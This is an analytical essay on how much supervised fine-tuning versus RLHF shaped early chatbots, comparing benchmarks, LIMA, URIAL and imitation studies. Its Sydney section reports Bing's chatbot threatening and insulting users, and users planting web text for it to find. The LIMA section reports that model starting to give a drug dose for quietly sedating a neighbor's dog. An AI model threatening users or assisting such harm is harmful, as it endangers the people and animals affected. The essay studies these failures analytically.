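Google continued with academic tasks on a larger scale. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch, it introduced a collection of 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. It used them to train Flan-PaLM, based on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and the much smaller Flan-T5 models.

*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou et al., 2023) tested what its new data added by training the same 3-billion-parameter model on different collections. On MMLU, the test of 57 subjects, the model scored 50.3% with the new collection, 46.1% with an expanded version of T0's data and 41.4% with the original FLAN data. The version trained on the new collection also scored slightly higher than a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on about 2,000 tasks, which scored 49.1%.

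Part of the improvement came from mixing prompts with and without solved examples, and from adding answers that included the reasoning. Scores on unfamiliar tasks also kept rising as the researchers added training tasks, except with the smallest model.

Longpre and colleagues knew that human feedback had produced strong results on open-ended requests while somewhat lowering academic scores, and they saw it as something to add to instruction tuning. But they also thought instruction tuning alone showed "great promise" for producing answers that people prefer, and called it an open question how far developers could get without expensive human demonstrations or ratings. Flan V2's 3.2% win rate five months later suggests that developers could not get very far this way, at least with a 13-billion-parameter model and a judge that favors long answers.

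### Academic tasks as one ingredient

Wang and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of data in a human-written mixture of 200,000 academic examples, 15,000 from Dolly and 35,000 from Open Assistant. Training on this mixture instead of Open Assistant alone raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's MMLU score from 43.3% to 50.2% and its score on school mathematics problems from 15.0% to 38.5%. But the model's win rate fell from 58.1% to 35.0%, and it produced hateful text 76.9% of the time instead of 5.2%, apparently because the academic examples outweighed the assistant-style ones.

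Later developers kept academic tasks but gave them a smaller role. *Tulu 3*, an open training recipe from 2024, has a supervised mixture of 939,344 examples. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) lists the mixture's FLAN data under "Knowledge Recall", alongside categories for general chat, mathematics, coding and safety. *Tulu 3* reports that when the developers removed WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, performance on most skills fell slightly, with the largest drop on AlpacaEval, the test of open-ended answers.

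The mixture for Olmo 3, a fully open model from late 2025, shows the proportions more clearly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of Olmo 3's procedure, reproduces the figures:

| Data | Supervised examples | Share of about 2.1 million | Preference pairs | Share of about 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 89,981 | 4% | 16,120 | 11% |
| WildChat | 302,406 | 14% | 30,248 | 20% |
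| Tool use | 227,579 | 11% | – | – |
| Python programming | 186,345 | 9% | 24,096 | 16% |

FLAN's tasks are now a small part of fine-tuning data, which is mostly conversations, code and tool use. They also supply some of the prompts for preference training, so developers no longer treat instruction tuning and preference training as alternatives.

Using conversations can also reduce the number of training examples needed. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) built a training mixture from WildChat prompts and open models' answers. It outperformed Tulu 3's mixture with only 40% as many examples. The *RLHF Book* similarly advises that the best prompts resemble the tasks the model will face in use.

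We can't use these newer mixtures to learn what human demonstrations alone would have done for ChatGPT, because chatbots wrote many of the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes replacing older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

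## Evidence from text-davinci-002 and the first Bing Chat

OpenAI never released ChatGPT's supervised model, but two commercial products give some idea of how it might have performed. One is text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with FeedME, its supervised method. Eight months later, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO. The other product is the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which threatened and insulted some users and may have had no RLHF. Neither company designed these releases as experiments, so other things changed along with the training method.

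### Scale's tests

Scale AI compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 soon after the newer model came out. Scale makes its money from human feedback and had sold OpenAI the feedback used to train text-davinci-003, so it had a reason to want that model to do well.

In the first test, the models sorted 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. When the prompt contained four labeled examples, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002, and about as well as text-davinci-002 did with examples. Text-davinci-002 must therefore have dropped to roughly 60% if Scale meant percentage points, or roughly 70% if it meant a relative difference.

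Four examples in the prompt helped text-davinci-002 about as much as all of OpenAI's changes in the new model. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its larger models, which RLHF improved only when the prompt gave them little guidance. This is the improvement that matters for a chatbot, since few people put labeled examples in their questions.

Scale also asked the models to explain their classifications. Its contractors compared 100 pairs of explanations and preferred text-davinci-003's about 75% of the time, even though only text-davinci-002 had an example to follow. A 75% win rate is a lead of 191 Elo points, close to the 176 points by which InstructGPT beat its supervised baseline. But with only 100 pairs, the true rate could easily be from 67% to 83%.

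Text-davinci-003 was also much better at poetry. When Scale asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, text-davinci-002 wrote lines that mostly didn't rhyme, while text-davinci-003 rhymed nearly all of its lines. It also came closer to iambic pentameter when asked for it. People can judge rhyme more easily than they can produce it, so we would expect rankings to help with it.

But text-davinci-003 was wordier than text-davinci-002. Its summaries of the introductions to 60 Wikipedia articles were about 65% longer. When asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002, and never wrote fewer than 32. Scale thought the extra text was usually worth having, but recommended the older model to customers who wanted brevity. Because judges tend to favor longer answers, the 75% win rate for explanations may be too high.

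### Benchmark scores from outside OpenAI

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, tested both models and their base model, code-davinci-002, on 24 benchmarks. The table shows seven of them.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Base model | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 5 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
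| MBPP (short Python programs) | 3 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 1 | 84.9 | 66.0 | 56.2 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 1 | 54.2 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

Text-davinci-003 did better than text-davinci-002 on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, but better than the base model on only 11. Many of its gains therefore reversed losses from FeedME. In school mathematics, for example, text-davinci-002 scored 13 points below the base model, and text-davinci-003 recovered 12 of those points.

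Programming improved far more, with the HumanEval score nearly doubling from 29.3 to 57.6. Part of this gain may come from better instruction following, because Zheng and colleagues graded whatever text the model wrote, and a model that misunderstood the expected format could score zero on a problem it could solve. On MBPP, where three examples showed the format, the gap was only 7 points.

Ye and colleagues tested the new model on 21 datasets and found that it did about as well as text-davinci-002 at most tasks but worse at two, judging whether a film review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same thing. They concluded that RLHF had made the answers more human-like without directly improving performance. Their datasets tested language understanding, mostly by asking for labels, and included no mathematics or programming, where Zheng and colleagues found some of the largest gains.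 Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) also covers both models, but it leaves out their base model, so it can't separate new gains from recovered losses.

### What else changed between the two models

The benchmark gains are somewhat doubtful as evidence for PPO. In the InstructGPT experiment, PPO lowered GPT-3's scores on academic tests, but here nearly every score went up. People's rankings of letters and product descriptions seem unlikely to have taught a model to solve about a quarter more mathematics problems, so OpenAI may well have changed something besides the algorithm.

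OpenAI had eight months to make other changes. By November it could have had better demonstrations and more programming requests from customers. It had warned in its model index that the data might differ between models. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that OpenAI could also have used a recently published technique that improves a finished base model with about 0.1% more compute. Any of these changes would make PPO look more effective than it was.

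The comparison may also understate what human judgments contributed, because text-davinci-002 had already been trained on highly rated answers. A model trained only on demonstrations might have been further behind.

Christiano's phrase "real but modest" fairly describes most of the benchmark scores, but not the poems, the explanations or the reviews without examples, which are closer to what people use a chatbot for.

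### Sydney

Users of Microsoft's chatbot, codenamed Sydney, soon found that it could be hostile. When it discovered that a user named Marvin von Hagen had posted its confidential rules on Twitter, it told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". The blogger thezvi collected this and other examples in *AI #1*. The LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* called them worse than anything its author had seen people trick ChatGPT into saying, and said the fine-tuning seemed surprisingly bad.

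In a comment on that post, Gwern Branwen conjectured that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had fine-tuned in a hurry on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Willison wrote that this matched some of his own suspicions. Gwern had several reasons:

- Microsoft had only about ten weeks between ChatGPT's launch and its own. Even if it had started in the summer of 2022, when it first saw the new model, RLHF would have been hard to set up in time, whereas supervised fine-tuning is easy.
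- OpenAI and Microsoft were partners but also competitors, and OpenAI had little reason to hand over years of human feedback.
- Sydney often repeated itself, as base models do. ChatGPT didn't, presumably because raters had marked repetition down.
- Microsoft's head of responsible AI engineering gave a long public account of how the company had made the chatbot safe. She described fine-tuning, classifiers and simulated conversations, but never mentioned a reward model or reinforcement learning.

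These are good reasons to suspect that Sydney had no RLHF, but they are all circumstantial. A company can leave a training stage out of a public talk for many reasons.

### The argument between Habryka and Christiano

Habryka took Gwern's conjecture as new evidence in his dispute with Christiano. He argued that if Microsoft had spent months on the best available substitute for RLHF and ended up with Sydney, the substitute was not good enough. He called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

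Christiano agreed that Sydney was probably a supervised model, but thought Microsoft had trained it badly, "much worse than is achievable with SFT on highly rated data". He argued that the lack of reinforcement learning could not explain Sydney's repetition, because text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA were also trained without reinforcement learning and did not have this problem.

This reply is strong on repetition but weaker on threats. Neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA had been used by a public like Sydney's. Both were also trained on human ratings, so they don't show what demonstrations can do alone.

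Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation, though he doubted it. He offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training and no RLHF. This prediction went untested because Microsoft was using RLHF in at least some versions of the chatbot by 1 March. Microsoft had also changed the prompts and limited the length of conversations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

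### What has come out since

Gwern was right about the base model. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi wrote that Bing had been running an "early version" of it for five weeks, GeekWire reported. Gwern then added a note to his comment saying his whole conjecture had been confirmed, but Microsoft had confirmed only the base model and hadn't mentioned RLHF.

Most of the rest comes from Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at the time and answered users' questions on Twitter. He also discussed Sydney on the podcast Latent Space in 2026.

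| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model did Bing Chat use at launch? | An early version of GPT-4 | Microsoft, March 2023 |
| Did it have RLHF at launch? | Unknown, but probably not much | Gwern's inference |
| Did it have RLHF later? | Yes, in at least some versions | Parakhin, 1 March 2023 |
| Was its personality an accident? | Not entirely; Microsoft wanted it slightly edgy | Parakhin, 2026 |
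| Why did long conversations go wrong? | The model lost track of who had said what | Parakhin, February 2023 |

Parakhin tweeted on 1 March that the chatbot's new modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Gwern read this as a sign that RLHF was new, but Parakhin could have written the same sentence if the models had always had RLHF.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, because it would take time to reduce inaccurate and bizarre responses. This supports the view that Sydney's training was incomplete, but the missing part could have been RLHF, more demonstrations or both.

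Sydney's failures may have come partly from GPT-4 itself. Schulman said that OpenAI's first attempt at fine-tuning GPT-4 also sometimes produced unhinged answers. The LessWrong post had also raised the possibility that this kind of failure might be harder to remove from a larger model. If so, comparing Sydney with ChatGPT, which had a weaker base model, exaggerates the effect of RLHF.

The personality Microsoft chose for Sydney also matters. Parakhin told Latent Space that his team had put a lot of work into Sydney's character, and had learned from experiments that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because that draws people in. Nobody at Microsoft wanted Sydney to threaten users, but a chatbot trained to be edgy will probably give more hostile replies than one trained to be bland, with or without RLHF.

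A user in India reported similar faults in an earlier Sydney on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch. He complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had called him "irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023), which could not verify the replies. Microsoft said it had been testing Sydney in India since late 2020 on earlier models. The first of these was Turing-Megatron, which Microsoft built with Nvidia, not OpenAI. We don't know which model the user was talking to. If it was one of the older ones, the hostility probably came more from Microsoft's fine-tuning than from GPT-4.

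Sydney could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not. Once people had published its strangest replies, it could find them, read descriptions of itself as unstable and keep responding that way. Some users planted text for it to find.

Because of these many differences, Bing Chat is a poor natural experiment, much less clean than the comparison of OpenAI's two models. It shows that rushed fine-tuning of a powerful base model can produce an alarming chatbot, but not that careful supervised training would have done the same.

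Habryka's claim that Sydney was commercially unviable is also doubtful. Microsoft never withdrew the chatbot. It cut conversations to five turns, and when Parakhin asked his followers whether to relax the limits slightly, 94% of the 64 who answered wanted still longer conversations. Fortune reported that Microsoft had opened the chatbot to everyone by mid-March. But Microsoft had a search engine to promote and could survive some embarrassment. A smaller company might have had to take Sydney down, as even Meta did with Galactica.

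### Average answers and bad ones

Gwern thought that Christiano relied on the wrong kind of evidence. Benchmarks contain ordinary questions that nobody wrote to provoke a model, so text-davinci-003's small lead in accuracy is weak evidence of how much money each model would make once hostile users could use it. An outrageous answer that turned up once in 1,000 responses would also probably not have appeared among Scale's 100 explanations and 60 summaries.

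Conversations can make a small difference between models much larger. Gwern argued that a model trained by imitation has trouble recovering from its own bad replies, whereas ChatGPT tended to snap out of it. Let $a$ be the probability that a bad reply follows a normal one, and $b$ the probability that a normal reply follows a bad one. If the conversation starts normally, the probability that the $n$-th reply is bad is

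$$P_n = \frac{a}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^n\right]$$

Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of giving a bad reply after a normal one. After a bad reply, the first model returns to normal 90% of the time and the second only 10%. A test of single questions would find no difference between them, because their first replies are equally likely to be bad. By the twentieth reply, the first model's chance of a bad reply is still about 1.1%, while the second's has risen to 8.2%.

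This may be why Microsoft missed the problem. Parakhin said that most people's conversations lasted one to three turns and that his team had only recently discovered how the model drifted in long ones. The drift also explains why a five-turn limit helped. Supervised training could also reduce the problem if contractors wrote examples of recovering from a bad reply, so the argument does not support reinforcement learning alone.

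The toxicity scores are the most direct evidence that preference training helps more with bad answers than with average ones. FeedME left the base model's score unchanged at 15.0. Text-davinci-003 scored 9.6, about a third lower, while its MMLU score rose by less than two points. However, good demonstrations can also greatly reduce toxicity. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA produced hateful text far less often after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on Open Assistant's human-written conversations.

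PPO did not make the model harder to confuse in general. Ye and colleagues altered laptop reviews to mislead the models about which feature a customer liked or disliked. On one set of altered reviews, text-davinci-002 was right 53.0% of the time and text-davinci-003 only 39.6%. With three examples in the prompt, the models scored about the same. Raters who mark down insults and threats teach a model to avoid them, but there is no reason to expect this to help it with a misleading laptop review.

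The evidence fits a limited version of the claim. Preference training seems to add little to accuracy when a prompt already shows the model what to do, but it seems to do more to help the model avoid the kinds of answer that raters dislike. It also noticeably changes the average answer, since people preferred text-davinci-003's explanations about three times out of four. It is less certain how much preference training reduces the worst answers, because neither product lets us compare a well-trained supervised chatbot with an RLHF version of the same model while thousands of people try to provoke them.

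## How far a small set of demonstrations goes

Microsoft may have trained Bing Chat on poor demonstrations, so its failures are weak evidence of what good ones can do. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested good demonstrations by fine-tuning a strong base model on a very small, carefully chosen set.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment (here, instruction tuning and RLHF) only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, because a format is much easier to learn than chemistry or French.

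### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, Meta's open base model, on 1,000 examples with the ordinary supervised loss. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) | How the team chose the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | Top answer, with a score of at least 10 |
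| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 | Top answer, with a score of at least 10 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | Sampled from moderated articles |
| Reddit stories and poems | 150 | 274 | By hand, from the most upvoted posts |
| Academic writing tasks | 50 | 92 | One random example per task, some edited |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 | Wrote them in a uniform style |

LIMA's thousand examples contained more text than their number suggests. The answers averaged about 685 tokens, for a total of about 685,000 before the team trimmed the longest texts. OpenAI's 13,000 or so demonstrations, which were far shorter and less detailed, came to only about 555,000 tokens by the averages in the InstructGPT paper.

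For the test, the team collected 300 new prompts, 230 of their own and 70 from Reddit. Crowdworkers compared an answer from LIMA with one from another model and chose the better one or said that neither was better.

| Opponent | LIMA equal or better | Opponent better |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |

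The figures in the middle column include ties, so they are not win rates. But Zhou and colleagues report that LIMA did better than text-davinci-003 overall, so if we split the ties evenly, LIMA's win rate against it must have been between 50% and 65%.

LIMA, a purely supervised model, thus beat one that OpenAI had trained with PPO. This is limited evidence for Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well, because the two models had different base models and nobody trained a version of LIMA with PPO for comparison. The evaluation also left out ChatGPT.

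The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner because both models started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The team trained it on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which an OpenAI model had written, and people still tended to prefer LIMA. The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasing numbers of Stack Exchange answers, and ChatGPT rated it about as helpful even with 16 times as much data of the same kind.

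### Follow-up questions and harmful requests

LIMA's original training set had no conversations, and in 10 live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After it was retrained with 30 added dialogues, it failed on only 1 of 46. If failures were independent, the probability of five turns without a failure would rise from about 11% to 90%. The test was small, but it suggests that a model can learn to converse from very few example dialogues.

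The demonstrations were less effective at preventing harmful answers. The training set included 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, in part or in full. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's dog to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to explain the dose.

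Zhou and colleagues conceded that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer. This fits Habryka's argument that average quality is a poor guide to whether a company can release a chatbot. But LIMA's training data included only 13 examples of how to respond to harmful prompts, and a company relying on demonstrations would have written many more.

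### The votes behind the examples

LIMA had no preference training, but human preferences helped select its data. Of its 1,000 examples, 550 came from Stack Exchange and Reddit posts that readers had voted on. Stack Exchange readers vote on several answers to the same question, much as OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. The LIMA team kept only the top answer, similar to how OpenAI discarded answers rated below 7 in FeedME.

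To test how much the selection mattered, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers. On a helpfulness scale of 1 to 6, ChatGPT rated it half a point lower than a model trained on filtered answers. The filter also removed answers that were too short, too long or in the first person, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the votes.

The other examples involved human judgment too. The researchers wrote their 200 answers in a style that had worked well in early experiments, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. They also chose the final version of LIMA by reading its answers to 50 practice prompts.

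Still, this differs from RLHF because the voters judged what other people had written, so their votes contained no information about LIMA's own mistakes. OpenAI could also have used the same forum answers in 2022 without paying anyone to rank them. LIMA is therefore fair evidence of what a company could do without a preference-training stage, but not of what it could do without people's judgments.

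### Three examples in a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to make an assistant without fine-tuning the base model. To measure how much fine-tuning had changed existing assistants, they first took answers from Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, and checked what its base model would have predicted at each token.

On average, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals. Words that carried facts were usually the same in both models.

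These percentages understate the change. At each position, the base model was given everything the trained model had written so far, so it was continuing a good answer that it hadn't started. On its own, it might have begun with another question and never reached the answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, point out that a weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves. Knowing which 5% to change, and how, can still be very hard.

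Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt that goes before every request. It contains general instructions and three sample questions and answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, two of which appear below.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
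| Base model with ordinary examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-chat | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, URIAL averaged 4.74, slightly above the RLHF version's 4.67 and almost level with ChatGPT's 4.75.

But URIAL also relies on earlier preference training. Ordinary examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average by only 0.28 points. Most of the improvement came when Lin and colleagues added instructions adapted from Llama-2-chat's and rewrote the sample answers in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. They presumed that human feedback had trained ChatGPT to favor lists. OpenAI had no ChatGPT to copy in November 2022, so someone would have had to work out this style without it.

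The method also did worse when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it independently in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. OpenAI gave them access to GPT-4's base model, so this is the test closest to ChatGPT.

| Score | GPT-4 base model with URIAL | Finished GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama-3-70B base model with URIAL | Meta's fine-tuned Llama-3-70B |
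|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 7.96 | 8.96 | 7.71 | 8.96 |
| Follow-up | 5.04 | 9.03 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Average | 6.50 | 8.99 | 6.40 | 8.74 |

With three examples, GPT-4's base model scored within a point of the finished product on the first answer but four points behind it on the follow-up. URIAL's examples each contain only one question, which probably explains some of the follow-up gap. When Zhao and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama two-turn examples instead, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though Meta's fine-tuned version scored 7.73.

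Lin and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's success came from always choosing the most likely token and penalizing repetition. With these settings but no examples, the base Mistral-7B model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Fine-tuned models were much less sensitive to these settings.

### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues looked for the least training that would make a base model follow instructions. They removed the prompts from LIMA's examples and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 only on the answers. They also tried training it on a single kind of task and writing simple rules to adjust a base model's word choices. They used AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length, to compare each version with the same model trained normally on LIMA's data.

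| Change to the base model | Win rate against normal training on LIMA's data |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| LIMA's answers without the prompts | 43.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules and no training | 24.4% |

The three rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer got longer and less likely to repeat words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. None of the rules depended on what the user had asked.

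Training without prompts works because the base model can already match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues found that it assigned a higher probability to a question's right answer than to an answer to some other question 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the model trained on LIMA's data. But the base model assigns both answers a low probability compared with other continuations, such as another question.

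The unmodified model was about 644 Elo points behind the normally trained one, and the three rules cut this gap to 196. Much of the gap between a base model and a basic assistant is therefore easy to close, which is a reason not to give supervised fine-tuning too much credit for beating an unprompted base model. Similarly, a good prompt removed nearly half of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3.

These methods used little or no ranking of assistants' answers. The poems, recipes and chess games were not assistant answers, and the rules required no demonstrations, although the team adjusted the rules using practice prompts. Training on LIMA's answers does depend on the forum votes that helped select some of them. But the opponent was a small model without preference training, so a model that wins 43.3% of comparisons against it is still far from matching ChatGPT.

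Developers increasingly include instructions and answers in pretraining data, which could also make these results less surprising. To reduce this risk, Hewitt and colleagues repeated the experiments on OLMo, an open model whose developers had not deliberately included such data. Training without prompts did equally well on OLMo, with a win rate of 43.7%.

### Copying ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's launch, many developers trained open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT's ability this training transferred. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ShareGPT conversations.

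About 70 crowdworkers compared the best imitation model with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But imitation made the models perform worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter LLaMA | 13-billion-parameter LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
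| 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on similar questions helped the models a great deal, whereas varied conversations mainly taught them to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after. In those cases, a second answer from ChatGPT was also a list only 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before the training and 98% after.

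When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the imitation model wrote an overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, all completely wrong. A crowdworker with a few minutes and no training in the subject could easily miss the errors. The team had left out programming questions because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably.

Zhou and colleagues also used crowdworkers, so we should be cautious about LIMA's results, as with any human comparison, including those that favor RLHF.

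Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. Adding data barely changed the ratings, while using a larger base model raised both ratings and benchmark scores.

Their experiment also shows how easily supervised training can pass on the effects of RLHF. The imitation models were trained without human rankings, yet they learned ChatGPT's tone, layout and habit of declining some requests, and they became less toxic. OpenAI had already paid for the judgments behind those habits. ShareGPT users also chose which conversations to post, and probably favored good ones. Both kinds of judgment probably contributed to the high win rates of models trained on ShareGPT.

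### What a thousand examples leave out

Neither LIMA nor URIAL mainly tested problems with checkable answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems.

| | Trained on LIMA's data | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% |
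| Share of comparisons won, with GPT-4o as judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o, acting as judge, overwhelmingly chose the responses of the model that solved far fewer problems, apparently because they sounded more like a chatbot's. A model can therefore have a high win rate even when its answers are much worse and the judge is capable.

They also counted different kinds of mistakes as they added training examples. Errors of format leveled off after only 100, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning kept falling. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

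$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Doubling the data multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 4, each doubling would raise accuracy by about 19%. The researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if customers believe that more of it helps. But their test problems have right answers, so the accuracy figures don't depend on anyone's taste. The mathematics examples also came from a standard training set, so the gain didn't depend on human rankings of chatbot answers.

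*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It defined superficial knowledge as what a base model can gain from changes to its last layer alone, which turns its internal calculations into word probabilities. Changing that layer was enough to match a fully trained model on safety and toxicity, but not on mathematics or TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. The paper used a finished assistant as the target, so it shows how simple that assistant's safe behavior was to represent, but not whether developers could have found that behavior without preference training.

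*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model in which a minimal amount of supervised fine-tuning taught the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. But the rewards came from checking whether answers were right, so this isn't evidence about rewards based on human preferences.

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert agrees with the hypothesis that developers mostly draw out what a base model already contains, but objects to calling the result superficial. He compares this process to Formula 1, where a team can make a car much faster during a season without replacing its chassis or engine. His group raised an open model's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

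### A short program can be hard to find

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, suggest measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\left\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\right\}$$

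Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is the program's length in bits. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the parameters. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a short program can reach the target score if it can use a pretrained model.

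Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but any working program gives an upper limit. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6%.

This strongly supports the idea that the ability was already there. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that base models often needed much longer programs to do their best. On a test of following precise instructions, the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 25 million bits. After post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. This reduction matters a great deal to chatbot users, who type a sentence or two rather than three megabytes of examples.

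Post-training also raised the best scores. The highest GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Some of that gain may have come from familiarity with the test, since the developers had included training data for both tests in post-training.

But the measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. URIAL's prompt is only about a thousand tokens long, but it uses a style that OpenAI developed with the help of many human judgments. Many of the shortest programs in this study were URIAL prompts or similar sets of examples, so some of them also benefited from that earlier work.

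Measured in bits, human rankings contain little information. A ranking of nine answers can carry at most $\log_2 9!$, or about 18.5 bits. Even if contractors had ranked nine answers to every one of InstructGPT's 33,207 reward-model prompts, the rankings would total at most about 613,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes. RLHF could therefore change very little of what a model knows, but it could still have been how OpenAI found out which answers people wanted.

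## What later ablations say about preference training's share

Testing a model before and after preference training is the direct way to measure how much human rankings change it. Since 2023, several groups have published such tests for open models.

### 10,000 human comparisons on a small model

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues tested several ways to use the same human judgments. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 examples, then had crowdworkers pick the better answer in pairs of its responses to 10,000 other instructions. They trained the model further on these choices, and crowdworkers compared each version's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 new instructions.

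| Version of LLaMA | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% |
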